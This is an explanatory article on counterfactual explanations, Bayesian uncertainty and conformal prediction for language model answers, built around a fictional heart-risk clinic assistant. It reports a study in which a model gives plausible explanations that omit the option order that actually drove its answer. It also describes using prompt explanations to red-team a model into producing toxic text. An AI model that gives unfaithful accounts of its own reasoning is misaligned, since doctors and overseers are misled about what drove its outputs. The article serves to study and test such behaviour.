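# Counterfactual explanations, Bayesian uncertainty and conformal prediction for language model answers

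## What each tool can say about a language model's answer

Counterfactual explanations, Bayesian uncertainty estimation and conformal prediction are methods for examining a single output of a machine learning system without needing a full account of how the system works. A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output in a specified way. Bayesian methods estimate how unsure a model is. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers and limits how often that set will miss the correct one. All three developed around systems that sort inputs into categories or predict numbers. Researchers are now adapting them to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which produce free text.

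Take a clinic with an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads a short description of a patient and answers "high risk" or "low risk" of heart disease, followed by a paragraph of reasons. Today's patient is a 58-year-old man who smokes, has high cholesterol and feels tightness in his chest when he climbs stairs. The assistant answers "high risk". His doctor may want to know what in the description produced that answer, how unsure the model is, and how often such answers are wrong. (Clinic and patient are fictional, and all numbers about them, wherever they appear, are invented figures.)

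### One prompt, many answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the notation of *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), the probability of token $j$ is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

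where $z_j$ is the token's logit and $T$ is a setting called temperature. Suppose only "high" and "low" are in play, with logits of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, "high" has a probability of 73%. At 0.5 that rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. What the doctor sees on the screen is one draw out of a great many possible texts. If the assistant reasons in writing before its verdict, chance has been at work long before the word "high" comes up, because each token drawn shifts the probabilities of the ones after it.

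The doctor could send the same description 100 times and get "high risk" 80 times and "low risk" 20 times. That 80% is a behavior rate, the share of repeated answers to one prompt that have a given property.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes this randomness, which designers choose, from randomness caused by the implementation. Setting the temperature to zero removes the first kind, because the model then always takes the most probable token, but in practice the outputs still vary. Computers round numbers, so the order in which a chip adds them changes the last digits, and that order can depend on which other prompts the chip is processing. In a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He attributed most of this variation to the changing load on the servers (quoted in Willison, 2025). *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*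 (2025) adds that the small differences compound over tokens and turns, and that Google describes its outputs as mostly deterministic.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran exam questions through four models small enough for a single chip, each time alongside a different batch of other questions, and compared the token probabilities between runs. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. If that carries over to the clinic, answers about borderline patients are the most likely to flip because of other users' queries being processed at the same time.

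Anyone explaining a single answer therefore has to choose between explaining why the model sampled that answer, which is only a matter of chance, and explaining why the answer had the probability it did.

### Three senses of "why"

When the doctor asks why the assistant answered "high risk", she may be asking which part of the description mattered. Perhaps the assistant would usually have answered "low risk" to the same description without the smoking.

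She may instead be asking how the model computed the answer from the description. Some researchers study this by altering a model's internal state and observing how the output changes. Others break the network into small "circuits" and trace how information flows through them. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) object in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* that such methods require deep technical expertise, transfer poorly between model architectures, and may not produce anything that the people affected can interpret.

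Or she may be asking which training texts led the model to connect smoking with heart disease, and whether they were cardiology guidelines or forum posts.

Deleting the smoking from the description and running the model again can show that smoking affected the answer, but not why. The result would be the same whether the model had learned sound medicine or had learned that smokers in its training texts tended to fare badly.

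Counterfactual explanations address only the question about the input. Bayesian methods and conformal prediction address how reliable the answer is, not "why" the model gave it in any of these senses. Bayesian methods do use the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but to measure uncertainty rather than to trace the computation.

### Where the tools come from and what they need

Work on counterfactual explanations in machine learning owes much to a problem in advertising. Companies did not want their ads next to pornography or hate speech, so automatic classifiers screened web pages, but nobody could tell a customer why a page had failed. *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) defined an explanation as a set of words in the document such that deleting all of them changes the document's class, but deleting only some of them does not. For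 one page classified as adult content, the set had six words, including "welcome". That word makes sense as a clue because many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and has them confirm their age.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, brought a similar idea to the law. Scholars were arguing over whether the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and what an explanation could usefully contain when the algorithm has millions of variables. The paper proposes telling people what would have changed the decision, without explaining how the algorithm works. For example, a bank could tell an applicant who earns £30,000 that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. She could then understand the refusal, contest it or try to change her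 situation. The form comes from the philosophy of knowledge: "If q were false, S would not believe p." Wachter and colleagues stress that such a statement describes the believer and may have little to do with reality, as when someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn. In the clinic, "without the smoking, the assistant would have answered low risk" describes the assistant and is no evidence of what quitting would do for the patient's heart.

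This definition is hard to apply to language models, because the output can change even when the input doesn't. If the assistant answers "low risk" 20 times in 100 to the original description, a single "low risk" after an edit doesn't show that the edit caused it. Goethals and colleagues therefore look at how an edit changes the probability that the output has some property, such as toxicity, which a second program detects. For the 58-year-old, a search through possible edits might find that deleting the mention of smoking lowers the rate of "high risk" answers from 80% to 30%.

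Ordinary training produces one setting of a model's weights. A Bayesian approach treats the weights as unknown, starts with a probability distribution over possible settings, and updates it on the data to get a new distribution called the posterior. If settings that fit the data about equally well give different answers for this patient, the data are not enough to determine which answer is right. More data could reduce this kind of uncertainty, which statisticians call epistemic, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the case itself.

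Nobody can compute the posterior over billions of weights exactly, so every method approximates it. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty estimation for language models, lists eleven Bayesian methods. Five require full training, two require fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), and four work on a finished model. All eleven need the model's weights.

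Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out conformal prediction in a 2005 book. Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024), illustrate it with a model that reads clinical reports and names a disease, which is close to the assistant here. The clinic picks an error rate it can live with, written α; say 10%. It gathers a calibration set, held-out descriptions of patients whose correct answers it knows, and uses the model's scores on them to fix a threshold. For a new patient it keeps every answer that passes. The set $C(X)$ for a patient $X$ then contains the correct answer $Y$ with a known minimum probability:

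$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The output for the 58-year-old might be "high risk" alone. It might also be "high risk or low risk", which means the method could not narrow the answer down at that error rate. The 90% guarantee holds on average over patients, so the chance that this man's output includes his correct risk level may not be 90%. The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling calibration patients and new patients together would not change their joint distribution. A clinic that calibrates on routine check-ups and then moves the assistant to the emergency room can no longer rely on the guarantee.

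| Tool | Question it answers | Access to the model | Labeled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | What would have had to be different in the prompt for the answer to change? | Text only, with many repeated runs | No correct answers; only a way to recognize the property of interest in an output |
| Bayesian methods | How far do the settings of the weights that the data support disagree about this answer? | Weights | Examples for fitting the posterior, often the training or fine-tuning data |
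| Conformal prediction | Which answers belong in a set that misses the correct one no more often than a chosen rate? | Text only or token probabilities, depending on the score | Held-out questions with known answers, around 1,000 for most purposes |

### How much of the model a user can see

For many users, the access column determines which tools they can use. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, the user gets only the generated text. Gray-box access adds signals such as token probabilities, and white-box access also includes the model's internal representations and weights.

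Customers of the leading companies mostly have black-box access. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells them to remove the temperature and token-probability settings from any request in which the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't be run without reasoning, though the smaller GPT-6 Luna can. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude. That layer ignores requests for token probabilities and for a fixed random seed, and it returns exactly one answer per request. A clinic that wants a behavior rate from 100 answers has to send the description 100 times and pay for each request.

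This rules out all eleven Bayesian methods for closed models, though they can still be used on models whose weights are public. The usual substitute is to collect repeated answers and measure how far they agree. Studies disagree on how well this works. Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming, and two measures of agreement did best overall. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested similar measures on much harder questions and found them close to chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the same code behaved as expected on easy short-answer questions. The difficulty of the questions probably explains much of the gap, because a model that makes the same mistake every time looks certain on these measures.

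### Convincing reasons and calibrated probabilities

The assistant already writes a paragraph of reasons and will state a confidence level if asked. Both are easy to get, and a doctor might well use no other tool.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the reason for caution about a model's explanation of its own answer. An explanation is plausible if it fits human reasoning and understanding, and faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. Training on human writing and human ratings makes language models very good at giving plausible explanations, but doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to judge whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence about football. It picks option B, plausible, and explains that throw-ins are common in the game. When the two options are swapped,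 it picks B again, which now means implausible, and explains that midfielders do not usually take throw-ins. Neither explanation mentions the order of the options. A single pair of outputs could be due to chance, so a proper test repeats the swap over many questions.

The clinic can run the same kind of test. Suppose the assistant's explanation attributes its "high risk" answer to cholesterol. The doctor changes the cholesterol to normal and the rate of "high risk" answers stays at 80%, but when she deletes the mention of smoking, it drops to 30%. The explanation may be medically sound, but it is a poor account of what drove the answer. Tests of faithfulness generally have to work indirectly, by comparing inputs with outputs, because nobody has a true record of the model's reasoning to compare with the explanation.

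A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Hayes and colleagues checked this on 1,953 answers from seven models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. They sorted the answers into 15 bins by stated confidence and found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.299, or about 30 percentage points. Fitting a correction curve to answers already marked right or wrong reduced the gap to 0.034.

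Calibrated confidence can still fail to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Both before and after the correction, a correct answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one only 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If the assistant is right about 70% of all patients, it can attach "70% sure" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but the doctor still won't know which patients to worry about. A separate small model that Hayes and colleagues trained to spot wrong answers ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 86% of the time, but it was less well calibrated, with a calibration gap of 0.107. On four models absent from its training, the gap was between 0.21 and 0.30, until 100 labeled answers from each brought it below 0.09.

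If the data are exchangeable, conformal prediction's coverage guarantee holds however crude or poorly calibrated the scores are. Cruder scores produce larger prediction sets, so in the clinic more patients would be labelled "high risk or low risk".

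## Finding which parts of a prompt change the output

To find out which part of a prompt produces a property of the answers, an investigator has to edit the prompt and count how often the property appears. She first names a property that an answer either has or lacks, then chooses a classifier, which is any program or person that can decide whether an answer has it. She runs the original prompt several times to get a behavior rate, the share of answers with the property. Then she makes one edit, runs the edited prompt the same number of times, and compares the two rates. In the clinic, the property is a "high risk" verdict, which a few lines of code can read from the answer. Detecting toxicity or political slant usually requires a second machine learning model as the classifier, and that model makes its own mistakes.

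When the doctor edited her prompt, she already suspected that the mention of smoking affected the answer. Someone who doesn't know which part matters has to search for it, and in January 2026 Goethals and colleagues published a simple algorithm for this, PCE-1. A prompt-counterfactual explanation (PCE) applies Martens and Provost's definition to a prompt. It is a set of pieces of the prompt whose removal brings a score down to a chosen threshold, and removing every piece in the set must be necessary to reach it.

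### Four obstacles

Methods designed for categories and numbers are hard to apply to free text. Goethals and colleagues address this by treating the language model and the classifier as a single system that outputs a label or score, whatever the model writes.

Most older methods also treat the input as an unordered collection of features. A prompt has word order and grammar, so the investigator must decide how to divide it into pieces. Words work well for a headline, sentences for a long story prompt, and perhaps whole documents for an assistant that answers from a company's files.

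PCE-1 replaces the removed piece with underscores by default. The investigator could instead delete the piece or paraphrase it, but these edits test different things. "A man who ____" leaves the model to infer what the man does. Deleting the phrase leaves his smoking unmentioned, and "a man who has never smoked" rules it out. The rate of "high risk" answers could differ across these three versions, and each rate would be correct for the question its edit tests.

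The remaining obstacle is randomness, which PCE-1 handles by computing a score over many runs. As an example, Goethals and colleagues ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times through GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Most of the stories were negative in tone, but some were positive. Removing "horrible" raised the average tone above zero, so that word is the explanation for a user who cares about the average. Many of the stories were still negative, though, and a user who wanted almost no very negative stories would have needed a different explanation or found none. Similarly, in the clinic example, deleting the mention of smoking lowers the figure to 30%, which is below a threshold of 50% but still above one of 5%.

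### The search, step by step

Suppose the clinic's 20-word prompt reads "Patient is a 58-year-old man who smokes, has high cholesterol and feels tightness in his chest when he climbs stairs." With 10 runs per prompt and a threshold of 5 in 10, PCE-1 works as follows.

1. Run the original prompt 10 times. If the score does not exceed the threshold, stop, because there is nothing to explain.
2. Mask each word in turn, run each masked prompt 10 times and record the 20 scores.
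3. Accept as an explanation every word whose masking alone brings the score down to the threshold.
4. Combine the remaining words into pairs, then triples and so on, starting with the words that had the lowest scores by themselves. When a combination works, accept it and strike out every larger combination that contains it.
5. Stop after five explanations or 60 seconds.

Excluding the larger combinations keeps unnecessary words out of an explanation. This is a weak form of minimality, because a two-word explanation can still appear alongside a one-word explanation of the same output.

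The number of generations grows quickly as more words are masked at once. For a 20-word prompt with 10 generations per masked version, masking single words takes 200 generations, masking all 190 pairs takes another 1,900, and masking all 1,140 triples would take 11,400 more. This makes it hard to interpret a search that finds no explanation. For the headline "Netanyahu government votes to close Al Jazeera channel in Israel", every story that one model wrote leaned right, and PCE-1 found no explanation. Goethals and colleagues point out that such a failure can be informative, since it suggests that the tendency lies in the model and not in the wording of the prompt, but this holds only if the search had time to finish.

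### Three case studies

Goethals and colleagues tried PCE-1 on two small open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 1 billion. Both are very different from the models a clinic would buy.

| | Political leaning | Toxicity | Negative sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | News headlines | Fragments of sentences | Long story prompts |
| Unit | Word | Word | Sentence |
| Runs per prompt | 10 | 100 | 10 |
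| Score | Share of right-leaning stories | Share of toxic outputs | Average negative sentiment |
| Threshold | 5 in 10 | 5 in 100 | 0 |
| Explanations per prompt, at most 5 (Llama / OLMo) | 3.06 / 4.77 | 5.00 / 4.43 | 2.47 / 2.40 |

In the political study, each model wrote a news story for a headline, and a classifier, PoliticalBiasBERT, labeled the story left, center or right. The researchers kept headlines that led to right-leaning stories in most runs, a choice of side they call arbitrary. One headline, "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", led to right-leaning stories in 8 in 10 runs for both models. Masking "RFK" lowered Llama's rate to 3 in 10, as did masking "accusation" and "after" together. OLMo's rate fell to 0 in 10 with "Trump" masked and to 1 in 10 with "to" masked.

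The follow-up on new headlines is more convincing than the individual explanations. For OLMo, the researchers took the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their frequency in the prompts. Among 21,382 headlines outside the first analysis, the 100 richest in those words led to right-leaning stories 49.8% of the time, against 38.3% for 100 random headlines (p = 0.008). When the researchers replaced the 20 words with synonyms from ChatGPT, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit" and "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", the rate for the same 100 headlines fell to 31.4% (p < 0.001), below the rate for the random headlines.

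The gap between 49.8% and 38.3% shows that headlines containing these words tend to get right-leaning stories. That might be only because the words appear with certain topics, such as Israel or the International Monetary Fund. Replacing them with synonyms is a better test of the words themselves, because the topic stays the same. But there is no control that replaces 20 other words in the same headlines with synonyms, so it could be that any slightly clumsy rewording makes OLMo's stories less right-leaning.

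In the toxicity study, most prompts never led to toxic text. The researchers ran 1,000 prompts 100 times through each model and kept the worst. They then used the explanations for red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a system misbehave. New prompts built around five random words from the explanations led OLMo to toxic output 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for five random words from the most toxic prompts and 0.6% for the original collection. Only the increase from 2.3% to 3.0% is relevant to whether the explanations add anything. It is small compared with the variation between prompts, and the researchers report no significance test for it.

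The sentiment study has the same weakness. Paraphrasing the sentences in the explanations lowered the average negative sentiment of OLMo's stories from 0.39 to 0.28, while paraphrasing the same number of randomly chosen sentences lowered it to 0.31. The random selection included a sentence from the explanation in 31.6% of cases, which would shrink any real difference. The political study offers decent evidence that the search finds sentences that affect the output, while the other two studies mostly show that the procedure can be carried out.

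### How many runs it takes

The share of right-leaning stories fell from 8 in 10 to 3 in 10 after "RFK" was masked. If masking had no effect, the probability of the 11 right-leaning stories splitting at least this unevenly between the two sets of ten would be about 0.07 (two-sided Fisher's exact test). Even this large drop would therefore miss the usual 0.05 cutoff, even if "RFK" had been the only word tested.

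PCE-1 tests every word and accepts any that reaches the threshold. Suppose the clinic's true rate is 80% and none of the 20 words has any effect. Masking a word will still give a rate of 5 in 10 or lower about 3% of the time, so PCE-1 has a 49% chance of accepting at least one word that has no effect.

Choosing prompts for their extreme scores makes this worse. A prompt with a true rate of 70% scores 8 in 10 or better 38% of the time, so a collection of high scorers contains many prompts that were just lucky. On a second run, their scores tend to fall back toward their true rates, whether or not anyone has edited the prompts. At a true rate of 70%, a word with no effect passes the test 15% of the time, which gives about three false explanations for a 20-word prompt. The remedy is to discard the score used to select the prompt and measure the original again. Any effect the search finds should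 also be checked with new runs of both prompts. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that retested the effects of prompt edits this way and kept only those that reappeared, which about 90% did.

The simplest correction for testing many words is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 words, the cutoff drops from 0.05 to 0.0025. A fall from 8 in 10 to 1 in 10 gives a p-value of 0.0055, which misses the cutoff, so only a fall to zero would count. With 30 runs per prompt, smaller falls can pass. A fall from 24 in 30 to 9 in 30, or from 80% to 30%, gives a p-value of 0.0002.

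Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, give a rule for how the number of runs $k$ must grow with the number of edits $m$:

$$k \propto \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/(2m)} + z_{1-\beta}}{\omega}\right)^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the significance level, $\beta$ the accepted chance of missing a real effect, $\omega$ the size of the effect and $z_q$ the point below which a share $q$ of the normal distribution lies. With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\beta$ at 20%, testing 20 words takes about 1.9 times as many runs per word as testing one. Adding all 190 pairs of words raises the factor only to 2.6. The correction therefore adds fairly few runs per edit, and the total is large mainly because there are so many edits to test. The clinic could screen all 20 words with 10 runs each, then retest the best three with 100 fresh runs each and correct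 for only three tests.

A significant fall also doesn't show that the rate is now below the threshold. If the true rate after an edit were exactly 50%, a score of 3 in 10 or lower would still occur 17% of the time. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) uses an exact binomial test for this kind of question, to assess how often models comply with requests after misspelling, role-play or translation. It also computes the sample size needed for a 95% chance of detecting the difference. By the same method, if an edit lowers the true rate to 30%, about 65 runs are needed to show that the rate is under 50%.

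Everything above requires naming a property to measure. Rauba and colleagues also have a test for whether an edit changed the answers at all. They collect $k$ answers to each prompt and turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. They then measure the gap between how similar the original answers are to one another and how similar they are to the answers after the edit. To estimate the gap that chance would produce, they repeatedly shuffle all $2k$ answers into two new groups and recompute the gap, which needs no new model calls. In one study, they told models to answer a healthcare question in some role. Medical roles such as "doctor" did not significantly shift the answers of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Of the four other roles, two significantly shifted GPT-4's answers and three shifted GPT-3.5's. Several smaller models shifted even for medical roles.

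### Why "to" turns up as an explanation

The published explanations include many words like "to", "after", "on" and "in". Chance accounts for some of them, but not for OLMo's fall from 8 in 10 to 1 in 10 when "to" was masked in the headline about Trump. If the true rate were 80%, a result that low would happen about four times in a million. The masking changed the output, but the word "to" may have had nothing to do with it.

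Every edit to a fact in a prompt also changes the wording, and wording alone can change a language model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence instead, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases, a statistically indistinguishable rate. The 14.9% rate alone is therefore not evidence of gender bias.

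Yang and colleagues pair each targeted edit with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and changes about the same share of the tokens. The paraphrase serves as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial, and they count only the targeted edit's effect beyond the paraphrase's. When they reanalyzed an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The method still found clear gender bias on a task of guessing occupations from short biographies. They also warn against counting only flipped answers, since the probability of "yes" can fall from 95% to 85% without changing the answer. Where token probabilities are available, comparing them directly detects far more effects.

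PCE-1 has no control for the effect of masking itself, and the table of case studies suggests it needs one. OLMo averaged 4.77 explanations per headline, and the algorithm stops at five. If masking nearly any word changes the output, a row of underscores anywhere in a headline may be enough to make OLMo write a different kind of story. A rough check needs no extra computation, because the search has already masked every word. In the clinic's prompt, "is", "a" and "who" carry no medical information. Suppose masking "smokes" lowers the rate from about 80% to 30%. If masking those three words leaves the rate near 80%, the smoking matters, but if it lowers the rate to 40%, most of the effect comes from the gap in the text.

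A better filler would address the cause of the problem, but researchers disagree about which filler is better. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) recommends a dedicated mask token, arguing that it cancels a word's meaning without adding artificial information. That seems optimistic for models trained to continue ordinary text, in which such tokens are rare. Goethals and colleagues got comparable results with explicit mask tokens and underscores.

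Another model can instead fill the gap so that the text reads naturally. *LIME-LLM* (2026) applies this to LIME, an older method that scores words by observing how a classifier responds to many damaged copies of a text. Using fluent copies improved the scores by 34–135% on ROC-AUC, a standard measure of how well a ranking separates two groups. But the filler can add new information. If it turns "smokes" into "jogs", the edit removes a risk factor and adds a healthy habit, and the rate reflects both. Filling the same gap in several different ways would show how much the rate depends on the choice of filler.

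Replacing words with text chosen to change the output can also make the original words look more important than they are. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) test whether the words that a model names as important really are. They blank out those words, have the model fill the blanks to reverse the review's sentiment, and check whether the model's own label flips. With three words blanked, GPT-4o's label flipped for 93% of product reviews averaging 11 words, but for only 44–46% of film reviews averaging 213 words. Three new words can reverse the sentiment of almost any 11-word review, whichever words they replace, so without the same test on three random words, the 93% figure is weak evidence that the model named the right ones.

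### When the classifier is wrong

Some of the headlines that count as right-leaning are odd. PoliticalBiasBERT rated Llama's stories for "Fed keeps rates steady as it notes lack of further progress on inflation" as right-leaning in all 10 runs, and did the same for its stories about the seizure of a bank. Llama may have slanted the stories, or the classifier may associate financial news with right-leaning outlets. We cannot tell which from the scores, so an explanation of the scores may describe the classifier's behavior rather than Llama's.

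If the classifier recognizes a share $s$ of the answers that have the property and wrongly flags a share $f$ of those that lack it, then

$$\text{measured rate} = f + (s - f) \times \text{true rate}$$

With $s$ at 90% and $f$ at 10%, a true fall from 80% to 30% is measured as a fall from 74% to 34%. Errors that stay constant like this only make the change look smaller. It is more dangerous if the classifier's error rates change with the edit. For example, if masked prompts lead to choppier stories, and the classifier tends to label choppy stories "center", the measured rate falls even though the politics stayed the same. The practical remedy is to have people label a sample of answers from before and after the edit, without knowing which is which, and then compute $s$ and $f$ separately for the two groups.

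### Cheaper searches

Testing a long prompt takes fewer generations if you start with large pieces. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit from IBM whose MExGen method scores sentences first and then breaks up only the important ones. For a patient record of 30 sentences with 20 words each, testing every word 10 times would take 6,000 generations. Testing each sentence 10 times takes 300, and testing the words of the two most important sentences takes another 400. This method can miss a sentence in which one phrase raises the rate and another lowers it by as much.

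If a provider supplies token probabilities, MExGen can compute how probable the original answer becomes under each edited prompt without sampling new answers. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) similarly takes one fixed response and records the probability the model assigns to each token in it. These results apply only to one exact wording. An edit that merely moved probability from "high risk" to "elevated risk" would look important, even though the two phrases mean nearly the same thing.

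*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) makes no new calls to the model. It trains a small stand-in on past prompts and responses, then uses it to pick out the prompt sentences that best fit a given output sentence. Because the stand-in learns from observed data and not from edits, it could attribute an output to the mention of a cough instead of the mention of smoking if smokers' records in the clinic also tend to mention a cough. Only an edit to the prompt would reveal the mistake.

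### Contrasts for whole answers

PCE-1 searches for parts of the prompt to remove. A user may prefer to see a slightly different prompt alongside the different answer it would have produced. *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) presents a method, built at IBM, for finding such pairs. In one example, a model asked about right-wing conservatism replies that political trends are complex. When the question mentions only conservatism, the model contradicts that reply.

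Write $M(x)$ for the model's response to a prompt $x$, and $x_0$ for the original prompt. The search tries to solve

$$\min_x \; f(x_0, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g\big(x_0, M(x_0), M(x)\big) \ge \delta$$

where $f$ counts how many pieces of the prompt have changed, $g$ scores how far the new response differs from the old one in the respect that interests the user, and $\delta$ is the required difference. The score might measure whether the new response contradicts the old one, or whether it is less helpful. This removes the need for a fixed set of labels, because $g$ compares two responses directly.

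A second model fills the gaps, so the prompts stay readable. The simpler version of the search, m-CELL, tries replacing each piece, keeps the replacement that scores best, and repeats with the remaining pieces. A 20-word prompt takes at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 calls, while there are more than a million combinations of words that could be replaced. CELL, the fuller version, divides a limited number of calls between new edits of the original prompt and further edits of promising candidates, and gradually concentrates on the best.

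CELL was tested on 500 prompts about moral questions with two Llama 3.1 models. It found a less preferable response for 88–95% of prompts, depending on the model and the size of the pieces, and a contradictory response for 58–79%. Luss and colleagues also compared CELL with asking the smaller Llama to write a minimally edited prompt. CELL's prompts led to contradictory responses in 75–85% of cases, versus 12–15% for the prompts the smaller Llama wrote.

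That comparison somewhat favors CELL. Its search keeps trying until a classifier detects a contradiction, and a classifier of the same type then grades the result, while the rival method gets a single attempt. A more basic problem is that CELL runs each candidate prompt only once. Among dozens of candidates, some will get an unusual response by chance, and the search is designed to pick those. In the clinic, where the unedited description gets "low risk" 20 times in 100, the search would soon find an edit that seems to reverse the verdict but has no real effect. Before showing such a pair to the doctor, the clinic should rerun both prompts enough times to compare how often each gets "low risk".

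## Deciding what stays fixed in a what-if question

The doctor sees a "high risk" answer and wonders what would have happened if the description had left out the smoking. If she wants to know what the assistant tends to answer without that detail, she only has to run the edited prompt many times, as the word-masking search does. But she may want to know how this particular answer would have changed. Because that answer depended partly on chance, she would have to edit the description and reuse the random draws from the original run.

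In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal framework, the question about tendencies is interventional, and only the question about one past answer is counterfactual. By these definitions, the counterfactual explanations described so far mostly answer interventional questions, because they compare rates between two prompts.

### Replaying the same luck

Two teams worked out independently how to hold the luck fixed: Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. Both use a sampling recipe called the Gumbel-max trick. The software adds a random number $u_j$ to the logarithm of each token's probability $p_j$ and picks the token with the highest total:

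$$t = \arg\max_j \left(\log p_j + u_j\right)$$

If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigns it. The results look like ordinary sampling, but the model's probabilities ($p$) are separate from the random numbers ($u$).

Suppose a model has to name a color, and a change to the prompt shifts its probabilities while the noise stays the same:

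| Token | Noise | Original probability | Original total | New probability | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.49 | 0.7 | −0.16 |
| Red | 1.5 | 0.3 | **0.30** | 0.1 | −0.80 |
| Green | −0.3 | 0.2 | −1.91 | 0.2 | −1.91 |

Red won the original draw because its random number, 1.5, happened to be high. Under the new prompt, the same number is not enough for Red to win, so the answer would have been Blue. For a longer text, the software repeats this calculation at every position.

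In practice, nobody has a record of the noise. Someone who sees "Red" knows only that Red had the highest total, which is consistent with infinitely many sets of noise values. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore infer plausible values from the observed text. For each observed token, they draw a winning total, draw totals for all the other tokens on condition that they are lower, and subtract the log probabilities to get a set of noise values. Repeating this gives a range of counterfactual answers. In the color example, these would be Blue 56% of the time, Red 33% and Green 11%, compared with 70%, 10% and 20% in fresh runs of the new prompt. Red is more common than in fresh runs because its original win is evidence that it had a high noise value.

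Chatzi and colleagues avoid the guesswork by saving the state of the random number generator at each step. This only works for someone who runs the model and saves the states during the original run. In one test, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, and the researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence. When they reran the model with new random numbers, the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the saved states, it matched the original for another full sentence, but then Maeve was reunited with a lost love, whereas Lyra's story had been about a vanishing treasure.

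They also had the model invent people's census records, 114 of which were usable. The median income was the same for men and women, so comparing the medians would not have revealed the effect of changing a person's sex. When they switched it and replayed the rest of the record, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

Ravfogel and colleagues keep the prompt and change the model instead. They altered GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then replayed sentences that the unaltered model had written. In one original sentence, Bernard le Gendre established the museum in Paris in 1308. In the replay, Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. The edit had changed the founder and date as well as the location, though only 54.6% of the replayed sentences mentioned Rome.

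### The case for just running it again

In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) argues that most of this machinery is unnecessary. One practical objection is that replaying a run requires access to the sampler, which users of the popular commercial models don't have.

A model's probabilities also don't determine what the counterfactual answer would have been. Suppose two prompts each get "high risk" half the time and "low risk" otherwise. The software might flip a coin and answer "high risk" on heads for both prompts, or it might answer "high risk" on heads for the first prompt and on tails for the second. Both programs would produce the same proportions of answers. Yet if the first prompt got "high risk", the second would certainly have got "high risk" under one program and "low risk" under the other. Both teams acknowledge this problem and settle it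 by choosing the Gumbel recipe, partly because it tends to keep the original token. Another token can replace the original only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than the original's.

Beckers mainly objects to this preference for the original answer. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000 with equal probability, and the new prompt doesn't change the probabilities. The replay then always returns the original number. Someone looking for an edit that changes the answer is therefore using a method biased against finding one.

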